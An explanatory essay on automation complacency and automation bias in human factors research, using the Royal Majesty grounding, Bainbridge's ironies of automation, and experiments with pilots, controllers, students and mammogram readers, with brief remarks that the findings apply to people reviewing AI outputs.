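# Why people come to accept what automation tells them, and why telling them to stay vigilant fails

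## What complacency and automation bias mean

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Both terms come from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment, and both concern people who supervise a machine that is usually right. Researchers have studied such people since the 1980s in cockpits, control rooms, clinics and cars. The same concerns now apply to people who review the work of AI systems.

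### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away. No one was killed or injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

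About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose, for reasons investigators never established. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. This method does not account for wind or current, which pushed the ship steadily west-southwest over the next day and a half. The receiver signalled the change with chirps lasting one second in total, then displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected it. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated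 positions, and the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track.

This lasted for more than 34 hours. During that time, the officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. They also relied on an alarm for bad position data. The alarm compared the GPS position with one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was making the same calculation from the same instruments, the two positions matched and the alarm did not sound.

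The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent navigation system that uses radio stations on land. After the grounding it showed the correct position. Two of the three watch officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, and the chief officer recalled a difference of only about a mile on the last afternoon. The NTSB still concluded that no one was deliberately cross-checking, since regular comparison should have exposed the gap between the two positions, which grew as the ship drifted. The second officer, who had the last watch, said he considered Loran-C a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

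More evidence appeared as the ship neared land. At about 1845 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he accepted the target because the GPS and the map showed the ship on track. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights to port, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action.

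### From doing to supervising

On a ship without such a system, the watch officer gathers information about the surroundings and uses it to steer. On the Royal Majesty, the officer's remaining task was to confirm that the equipment worked and that the ship was following her track. The NTSB described such an officer as "out of the control loop". The autopilot manufacturer's operating manual had already warned that operators with little to do may fail to monitor the system.

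Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the general problem twelve years before the accident in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about process industries such as chemical plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to replace them with automation, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The machine does the routine work, while the operator has to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

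Routine work also kept operators in practice. Manual skills deteriorate without use, especially fine timing, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people more easily recall what they use often. They also build that knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Other knowledge lasts only for a shift. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system lacks that feel and has to decide on minimal information. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

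Monitoring automation is hard even for someone who stays attentive. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify each decision as it is made and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. And if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also doubted the usual remedy, making the operator keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty come close to demonstrating this. The officers copied coordinates from a screen that also showed "DR" and "SOL", and all of them testified that they had not seen those letters.

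Bainbridge's point about the decay of skill fits this case less well. The second officer had sailed as a licensed officer since 1984 and had joined the cruise line only on May 1, 1995, so he can hardly have lost his ability to look for a buoy after a few weeks on an automated bridge. Neither he nor any of the other officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge system before the Royal Majesty. He lacked adequate training in how the new equipment could fail, and he was not in the habit of using his old skills to test it. Skills decay over a longer time, and a lack of manual skill matters more for people who have supervised a machine for years, or who never learned to do the job without it.

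*AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's essay, applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which AI agents do the job and a human operator monitors them.

### The basic terms

Reliability is the share of cases in which a machine's output is correct. Checking an output means examining evidence independent of it before accepting it, and overriding it means rejecting or changing it. A comparison with Loran-C would have been a check by this definition. The hourly plots were not, however conscientiously the officers made them, because they relied on the same receiver.

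Researchers who measure complacency look for three features:

- a person is monitoring an automated system;
- the person monitors it less than some standard requires;
- the person misses something, or reacts late, as a result.

Under this definition, a driver who glances away from a reliable cruise control for two seconds on an empty road is complacent only if a reasonable standard requires closer watching and the driver misses a failure. Someone who checks as often as the standard requires may still miss a failure through bad luck, which is not complacency.

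Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a writer overlooks "form" where she meant "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. The Royal Majesty's officers made both kinds of error. They did not suspect the GPS while the position alarm was silent, and the second officer kept to the track on the map after the lookouts had described lights and water that should not have been there.

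The same episode can therefore involve both complacency and bias. Complacency is about how often a person looks at independent evidence, while bias is about what the person decides and on what basis. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

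Trust, by contrast, is the operator's expectation of how well the machine will perform. It influences how much people rely on a machine but does not determine it. An operator with high trust may still check when an error would be disastrous, and one with little trust may accept an output because there is no time to do anything else. Trust can also be too high or too low for how well the machine performs. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) contrasts the crew of the Royal Majesty, who trusted too much, with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

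### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The paper mills are a reminder that more suspicion is not always better. In 1997 Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, an engineer at the manufacturer Honeywell, proposed a scheme that covers both too much reliance on automation and too little. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions, so it includes complacency and automation bias. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) likewise starts from the finding that operators often underuse some aids and rely too heavily on others.

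According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, partly because even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time when faults are rare. Suppose that 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault, and that an alarm sounds for 99% of faults and 1% of normal readings. In 100,000 readings, the 100 faults produce 99 correct alarms and the 99,900 normal readings produce 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in eleven is genuine, although the device classifies 99% of readings correctly. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding to experience, and will sooner or later ignore a real fault. Designers cause this when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

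Disuse also has causes that have little to do with the machine's errors. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers stayed to prevent it. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, since an operator who keeps in practice knows that he can take over. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, so some apparent disuse may be a sensible way of staying competent. Checking everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cited a study in which operators did worse with a computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

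The last term, abuse, refers to designers or managers automating a function, or introducing automation into a workplace, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then consists of whatever tasks are left over, much as Bainbridge described. Parasuraman and Riley observed that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so their scheme traces some operators' faults to designers and managers. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB similarly cited the watch officers' overreliance and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had, but also the company's failure to train its officers adequately, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it.

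### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Some researchers would rather drop the word "complacency" altogether. Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, regard it as a folk label that blames the operator and explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their guiding example in *Human factors and folk models*. They objected that it substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. They also argued that it cannot be falsified. If an officer misses a warning, an investigator says that he was complacent and cites the missed warning as evidence. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that the field put less weight on uncertain states of mind and study the characteristics of human performance.

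Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that researchers can define and measure complacency. An experimenter can decide in advance how often a task requires people to check the raw data, then count how often they check it and record which failures they miss. If people monitored a reliable machine as closely as an unreliable one, the complacency hypothesis would be wrong. This answers the charge of circularity, at least in the laboratory.

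The three-feature definition is a weaker reply to the critics when applied to accidents, because investigators may settle on a standard only after they know what the operator missed. The Royal Majesty is a comparatively clear case because, before the accident, good seamanship already meant not relying exclusively on one source of position. One can therefore say without hindsight that the officers monitored too little. Calling them complacent adds nothing to that statement. The reasons lie in particulars such as the silent alarm, the small screen in another room and the GPS's years of accurate service. The critics are right that complacency does not explain such behaviour, but the term can still describe it. The definition comes close to what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for, since it mentions no state of mind.

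This disagreement is part of a wider change in how the field thinks about human error. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes the change as a shift from an "old view" to a "new view", which affects how organisations assign blame after accidents. Hollnagel and Dekker have since returned to Bainbridge's work in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which argues that the discipline tends to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of its common solutions would work without that variability. The case of the Royal Majesty offers some support for this, because the ship's lookouts, who were watching the sea and not the map, reported the lights of Nantucket and the shallow water ahead.

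## Why monitoring a reliable machine fails

Researchers have two main explanations for why people miss the failures of a machine they are monitoring. The first is that tasks compete for attention, so a person with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to the manual ones. The second is that people have a limited ability to keep watching, so a person whose only task is to look for rare events gets worse at it, often within half an hour. Both can happen at once, but they have different remedies, and the experiments distinguish them fairly well.

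### Attention moves to the manual tasks

Most later work builds on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They had to manually keep a marker on a target and manage the fuel. An automatic routine monitored a set of gauges and dealt with most malfunctions, but the participants also had to watch the gauges and catch the malfunctions it missed.

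The routine's reliability was the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, this stayed constant at about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two levels every 10 minutes. Participants with the variable routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant routine caught only 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

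People monitored the gauges well when they had no other task, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the gauges were hard to read or that half an hour of watching them was too much. They stopped monitoring well when they also had to steer a marker and manage fuel, two tasks that went visibly wrong if neglected.

Constant reliability seems to impair monitoring even when that reliability is low. Some of the participants with constant automation had a routine that missed about 44% of all malfunctions, which might be expected to make them watch it closely. The two constant groups caught an average of 33%, so if they were the same size, the people with the poor routine caught at most 66%, well short of the 82% in the variable condition. A plausible explanation is that people settle into a rate of looking when a machine behaves the same way all the time, and that changes in its behaviour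 keep them from settling. Neville Moray, a psychologist, later argued that settling on a low rate can be rational. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* describes a similar experiment with 24 non-pilots, who also detected significantly fewer failures when reliability was constant.

Real equipment fails far less often than the automation in these experiments, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made theirs fail only once in a session. Participants who also had manual tasks were poor at detecting that failure, and worse when it came late in the session. The other tasks were the same throughout, so competition between tasks cannot easily explain the effect of timing. People's limited ability to keep watching closely probably also contributed.

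### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most participants in these experiments had never worked with automation for a living, but professionals shift their attention in the same way. In one set of measurements, pilots flying without the autopilot spent over 50% of their viewing time on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. With the autopilot engaged, they spent about 20%. Pilots often use the time they save to look at the navigation display, which is reasonable because the route is still their job. This becomes a problem only if the autopilot stops holding the aircraft level while nobody is looking at the attitude indicator.

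*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) summarises Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the person. Poor vigilance and over-reliance on automation, which the analysis counted as separate reasons, were less common. The reports are mostly people's own accounts of their mistakes, though, and a pilot may find it easier to report a distraction than to admit having trusted the autopilot too much.

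The distinction between distraction and over-reliance is also somewhat artificial. Gawron's example of task distraction is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami on December 29, 1972, when the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. Wickens's lecture slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, list the same crash as a case of over-reliance on the autopilot. Both descriptions are right, because the crew could give the light their full attention while they relied on the autopilot to hold their altitude.

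Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation, with and without an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it. Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

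However, looking at a gauge is not always enough to catch a fault. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges from the flight simulation on the tracking display, so that participants had them in view the whole time they were steering the marker, but participants still missed faults. The obvious fix for a neglected display, moving it to where people are already looking, may therefore not be enough. Eye tracking can also underestimate the problem, since someone may look straight at a gauge while thinking about something else.

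### Experiments that did not find the effect

Four years before the 1993 experiment, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked for complacency and found almost none. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students spend two hours watching a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on it, looking for pairs at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of the students compared altitudes themselves. The other half had a computer aid that alerted them to such pairs. The aid flagged 22 of the 24 pairs, but missed one in the first half-hour and another near the end.

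Each of the 20 students with the aid therefore had two chances to catch one of its failures, and they caught 35 out of 40. The students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. All 40 students found the pair at the beginning, but in the last half-hour five of the aided students and four of the unaided ones missed it.

Thackray and Touchstone suspected that their instructions were responsible. They had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that an important part of their job was to act as a backup, and students tended to take these simulations seriously. The 1993 experiment suggests another reason. The radar task took place entirely on one screen, with no steering or fuel management to distract from it, so it was closer to that experiment's single-task condition, in which people also did well. The test was also not very sensitive, because a pair counted as missed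 only if a student failed to respond within 90 seconds, and a difference of one detection in 40 is weak evidence for or against a moderate effect.

A newer experiment, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), challenges a different part of the theory, that people look less at more reliable automation and so miss more of its failures. In it, 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Detection was mostly the same across the three levels, and eye tracking showed that people divided their attention among them fairly equally. They detected fewer failures when the workload was high.

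The evidence that a heavy workload harms monitoring is stronger than the evidence that people adjust their attention to each machine's reliability. The 2019 experiment did not compare variable with constant reliability, so its result does not contradict the advantage of variable reliability. People who watch three similar displays side by side may also form one impression of all of them. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives people no reason to look.

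How much of the work the automation does also matters. Wickens ranks automated aids by degree, from those that direct attention or suggest a diagnosis to those that choose an action and carry it out. He cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2013), which found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. He adds that people look less at the underlying process when the degree is higher. A person still has to examine a possible fault if the aid only highlights it, but has nothing left to do if the aid also fixes it.

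### First failures and stated trust

People are especially likely to miss a machine's first error after a run of correct performance. This is called the first-failure effect, and it is intuitive because people have no particular reason to expect a machine to fail until they have seen it fail. Wickens notes that a fault in very reliable equipment may occur 0.1% of the time across all users and yet never happen to a typical individual, who then treats the machine as if it does not fail.

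In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students with an aid took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the first conflict it missed, twice as long as the 14.1 seconds of students without one. A minority of very slow responses accounted for much of this difference. At the second miss, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, which was not a significant difference. The gap closed mainly because the unaided students, who had been comparing altitudes for almost two hours, had become slower, while the aided students hardly improved. Perhaps the first failure did teach the aided students to be more careful and tiredness cancelled out the benefit, but the data cannot show that.

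Other results suggest that one failure may not reliably make people more careful. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to let an automated system do a categorisation task. The proportion of students who used the system did not fall after it had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. These experiments measured whether people used the system, not whether they detected its failures, so they do not directly refute the first-failure effect.

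Wickens warns against identifying the people at risk by asking how much they trust the machine, because the correlation between stated trust and actual dependence is positive but often low. People ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and use automation they distrust if their employer requires it.

Questionnaires about a general tendency to complacency have had more success, but what they measure is unclear. Gawron reports a study by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 students filled in a 20-item scale of "complacency potential" and then monitored an automated system while doing tracking and fuel management by hand. Students with high scores were worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had trusted the automation and spent their attention elsewhere, their tracking should have been at least as good as other people's. Scores on the scale also correlated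 strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as overlooking signposts. The scale may therefore measure general inattentiveness.

### The limits of sustained watching

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Observers in his two-hour sessions watched the pointer of a clock-like device move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps.

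Mackworth's observers were about 10% less accurate after half an hour, and their accuracy then declined more slowly. This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US study of military teams, calls it the most ubiquitous finding in vigilance research. In most tasks the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In Mackworth's experiments, a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it.

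The size of the decrement depends heavily on the task. In a 1977 FAA experiment, 48 men watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Those with 16 targets on the screen took longer and longer to notice signals, while those with four or eight showed no decline. The decrement also depends on how hard the signal is to detect. Thackray and Touchstone's unaided students took an average of 19.8 seconds to find a pair of aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. But they did not get slower at noticing three Xs in place of an altitude, which anyone can see at a glance. People get slower at finding errors that they can detect only by comparing things, and many of the errors that supervisors of automation have to find are of this kind.

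In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed behavioural, neural and subjective measures and concluded that watching for rare signals is demanding. They found that it makes people less engaged and more distressed, increasingly so as the task gets harder. Grier and colleagues (2003) likewise reported that people in such tasks become more restless, tired and sleepy, and have more headaches. Researchers had long thought that these tasks were easy and that performance declined because people had too little to keep them awake. On the later view, attention is a resource that the task uses up faster than the person can restore it.

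The reports from Thackray and Touchstone's students only partly support this. On a nine-point scale, their average tiredness rose from about 5 to 7 over the two hours, and their boredom from 3 to 6. But they said the task took only average effort and was no harder at the end than at the beginning. Helton and Russell (2015), who work within the resource theory, describe a field still divided between underload theories, in which monotony causes the decline, and overload theories, in which the depletion of specific mental resources causes it. They reject the popular idea that people run out of general willpower. Under either kind of theory, a well-motivated person's performance can still decline.

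Researchers also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people distinguish signals from noise, separates two quantities. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between signals and non-signals as the observer perceives them, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. An observer may miss more signals because sensitivity has fallen, making signals harder to distinguish from non-signals. A higher criterion also leads to more misses, but it reduces false alarms too, because the observer perceives as much as before and reports signals less often.

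In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter over time while sensitivity held steady, but Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell, even when the criterion could play no part. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows that the question is still open. Many researchers have thought that slow tasks mostly affect the criterion and fast ones sensitivity, but recent work has challenged the evidence for losses of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested another explanation in 1963, which the review treats as a serious possibility: the observer may stop attending to the display for part of the time. Someone who is daydreaming reports no real signals and raises no false alarms, which in the statistics looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. If that is what happens, the two explanations for failed monitoring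 are closer than they seem, because a pilot who turns to other work and a radar operator who has none and daydreams have both stopped attending to the display.

### Rare errors are harder to find

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect occurs whether or not the searcher has been working for long. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were hasty key presses, because searchers caught most of the rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group then used harder images, closer to baggage X-rays, and found that searchers still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

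Earlier vigilance research supports this. The 2025 review describes an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) in which observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, observers detected a higher proportion of them but also gave more false alarms, as one would expect if people need less evidence to report something they see often.

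Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be even in someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a searcher has a good sensitivity of 3 and tries to give as many correct answers as possible. If half of the images contain a target, the best criterion lets her find 93% of the targets, with false alarms on 7% of the other images. If only one image in 100 contains a target, the best criterion lets her find just 49%, with false alarms on about 0.1%. Her eyesight and effort are the same in both cases. The calculation treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, which is wrong for weapons in luggage. A searcher who gave misses more weight would find more targets, but she would have to keep raising alarms that were nearly always false.

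As a machine becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer, and each one is harder for a reviewer to find. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from a machine that is 90% reliable and catches 80 of the 100 errors. The manufacturer then improves the machine to 99%, and the reviewer catches only half of the 10 remaining errors. The improvement is worth having, because the number of errors that get through falls from 20 to 5. But the reviewer now prevents 5 errors instead of 80 for the same amount of reading. An organisation that still expects the reviewer to catch 80% of the machine's errors will overestimate its safety.

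### Which mechanism governs which job

Competition for attention is the main reason monitoring fails in jobs where the supervisor also has other work, as when a pilot navigates while the autopilot flies, or an air traffic controller manages a busy sector with a conflict-detection aid. A manager therefore first needs to know what else the person has to do. Removing the competing tasks restored nearly perfect monitoring in a 1993 experiment, but few employers will pay somebody just to watch gauges.

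Radar operators and control-room staff on a quiet night can sustain attention for only so long, especially where the signs of trouble are subtle or the display is crowded. Reducing their workload further will not help them much and may leave them more bored. They need breaks, shorter watches and signals that are easier to see.

The low-prevalence effect matters most for people who judge one item after another, such as baggage screeners and probably also people who approve an AI system's outputs. Even a well-rested reviewer with no other duties may miss errors because nearly everything she sees is correct.

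Many jobs combine these conditions. A driver supervising an automated car has little to do but watch for rare failures, until a phone or a passenger distracts them. But inattention does not explain every accident. The second officer of the Royal Majesty, for example, heard his lookouts' reports and still followed the map.

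## Why people follow wrong advice from a machine

Inattention only partly explains commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine. Someone who makes one has usually noticed that a decision is needed and is thinking about it. In flight simulations by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, even professionals readily made these errors.

In a 1992 simulation of an engine emergency, some pilots had a paper checklist and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. The electronic checklist recommended the wrong action, and 75% of the pilots who used it followed its advice. Only 25% of those with the paper checklist made the same mistake. Pilots have to read the engine instruments to complete a paper checklist, but a checklist that senses the aircraft's state supplies some of the answers. They then have less reason to look at the instruments,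 where they would find the evidence against the advice.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported another simulation in 1998, with pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false alert, although other indications contradicted it. Afterwards, 67% recalled supporting signs that had not been there. The alert may have changed what they perceived, or they may have filled in the signs later because a real emergency would have produced them. Either way, a person's sincere statement that they checked and that everything agreed is weak evidence that they checked.

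### How the machine's answer replaces one's own

An operator watching several gauges has to notice a change, work out what it means and choose a response. If she has an aid that announces faults, its message usually arrives before she has done any of this, and it is more conspicuous than a pointer drifting towards a red zone. She can then accept or reject an answer instead of finding one herself. Accepting it takes one press of a button, while checking it means doing the work the aid was supposed to save. She also believes, usually with good reason, that the aid is better at this than she is. If the answer turns out to be wrong, she may feel only partly responsible.

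One laboratory experiment provides evidence on several parts of this account. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the study in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

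Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they should have followed the gauges or the map whenever the aid conflicted with them.

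On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, or 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid was nevertheless useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The almost exact match that Skitka points out between the aided students' performance and the aid's own reliability of 88% seems to be a coincidence. A student who always obeyed the aid would have got all of the 88 right and none of the 12. The real students got about 83 of the 88 right and between five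 and six of the 12, so they were not just copying the aid, though they did not check it consistently either.

The results support other parts of the account better than the idea that the students accepted the aid's messages to free their attention for steering. Their steering did not improve significantly, and they reported the same difficulty and effort as the unaided students. They may still have been avoiding the small effort of glancing at the gauges, without gaining enough to steer better.

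The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of the events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but they put both figures at about 82%. Commission errors were more common among students who believed that following the aid made their responses more accurate (a correlation of 0.59). That belief was correct on average, but it could not help them identify which instructions to reject.

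Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. But the students reported this feeling after their flights, so those who had followed the aid may have been describing what they did rather than why they did it.

Adding a second person does not seem to solve the problem. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 people monitoring alone with 48 pairs sharing the task, and found no difference in either kind of error. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and some researchers think a machine can have the same effect as a human partner. In the 1998 simulation, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but when Mosier and colleagues manipulated accountability themselves, they found no significant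 effect.

### Failing to look and failing to be persuaded

An operator may follow a wrong instruction for at least two reasons, even when a gauge contradicts it. She may never look at the gauge, which Skitka calls "short-circuited" analysis. Or she may see that it disagrees but give it less weight than the instruction. A more prominent gauge might help in the first case but would do little in the second, where she already has the evidence.

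Skitka's first experiment suggests that many students did not check the gauges. They knew the gauges were never wrong, so it would have been very odd for them to read one correctly and still obey the aid. The experiment did not record where they looked, though, and some may have looked at a gauge without taking in what it showed. The same lapse may explain why people described in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review called up all the information they needed to reject wrong advice and accepted it anyway. Participants in earlier experiments similarly missed faults on gauges that were right in front of them.

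Parasuraman and Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in a single model, which begins with a person's tendency to rely on a particular machine without checking it, called complacency potential. This tendency depends on the machine, especially how reliable and consistent it is, and on the person's trust and attitude towards technology. Circumstances such as a heavy workload then determine how much it affects behaviour. When the tendency takes effect, the person looks at the raw data less often or processes them less fully. This has no visible consequence until the machine fails and the person makes an omission or commission error.

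According to the model, the tendency also grows because each time a person skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one seems safer. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but a reliable machine rarely fails. If the person misses a failure and it has no immediate consequences, it seems like another success. People who check less therefore notice fewer of the failures that would make them check more often.

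Because the model centres on attention, it accounts for omission errors and for commission errors by people who did not look at the contrary evidence. It accounts less well for people who look carefully at that evidence, are not persuaded by it, and follow the machine. One could say that they processed the evidence inattentively, but this would be hard to disprove without an independent measure of attention. Their errors seem to need an explanation of how people weigh evidence.

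Wickens and colleagues (2015) compared two ways a diagnostic aid can fail, by giving a wrong diagnosis or by giving none. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system, some with an aid that was correct on several trials in a row and then failed unexpectedly. Both failures hurt performance, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. People who received no diagnosis took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which suggests that they had come to depend on the aid but could still do the work.

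This seems to conflict with the 2019 monitoring experiment, in which people overlooked an automated system's misses far more often than its false alarms, but the tasks were different. Unlike someone watching for rare faults, someone who already knows there is a fault can notice that the machine has given no diagnosis and look for one. A lack of output is therefore most dangerous when the person does not know there is a problem, while wrong advice is most dangerous to someone already looking for an answer.

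### Missed cancers in mammograms

A careful expert may have good reason to give a machine's output more weight than her own observation, and may still be wrong as a result. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) shows how this can happen in breast screening. Clinicians called readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. The researchers studied a computer tool that marked suspicious areas on the image so that readers would not overlook them. The tool's designers did not intend the marks as a diagnosis. A reader who had decided to recall a woman before checking the tool's output was not supposed to reverse that decision because the tool had marked nothing.

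Earlier studies had found that, on average, the tool helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. They had reported in 2004 that incorrect output from the tool affected readers' decisions in ways that complacency could not explain, and that even readers who distrusted the tool could be affected by it.

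The tool can lead to a missed cancer in three main ways. The reader may search the image less thoroughly. She may break the rule and treat a missing mark as a reason not to recall the woman. Or she may start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling anyone whose image has no mark, possibly without realising it. This last change can be a sensible response to a useful tool. The marks lead her to recall some women she would otherwise have sent home, and a screening programme can handle only a limited number of recalls, so she becomes stricter about images without marks.

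It can also be reasonable for a reader to decide against a recall because the tool left a feature unmarked. Suppose a reader sees 100 ambiguous features, 20 of which are cancers. The tool marks 90% of the cancers and 30% of the harmless features, so it leaves 2 cancers and 56 harmless features unmarked. An unmarked feature then has a 2 in 58 chance of being cancer, or about 3%, compared with 20% before the reader saw the tool's output.

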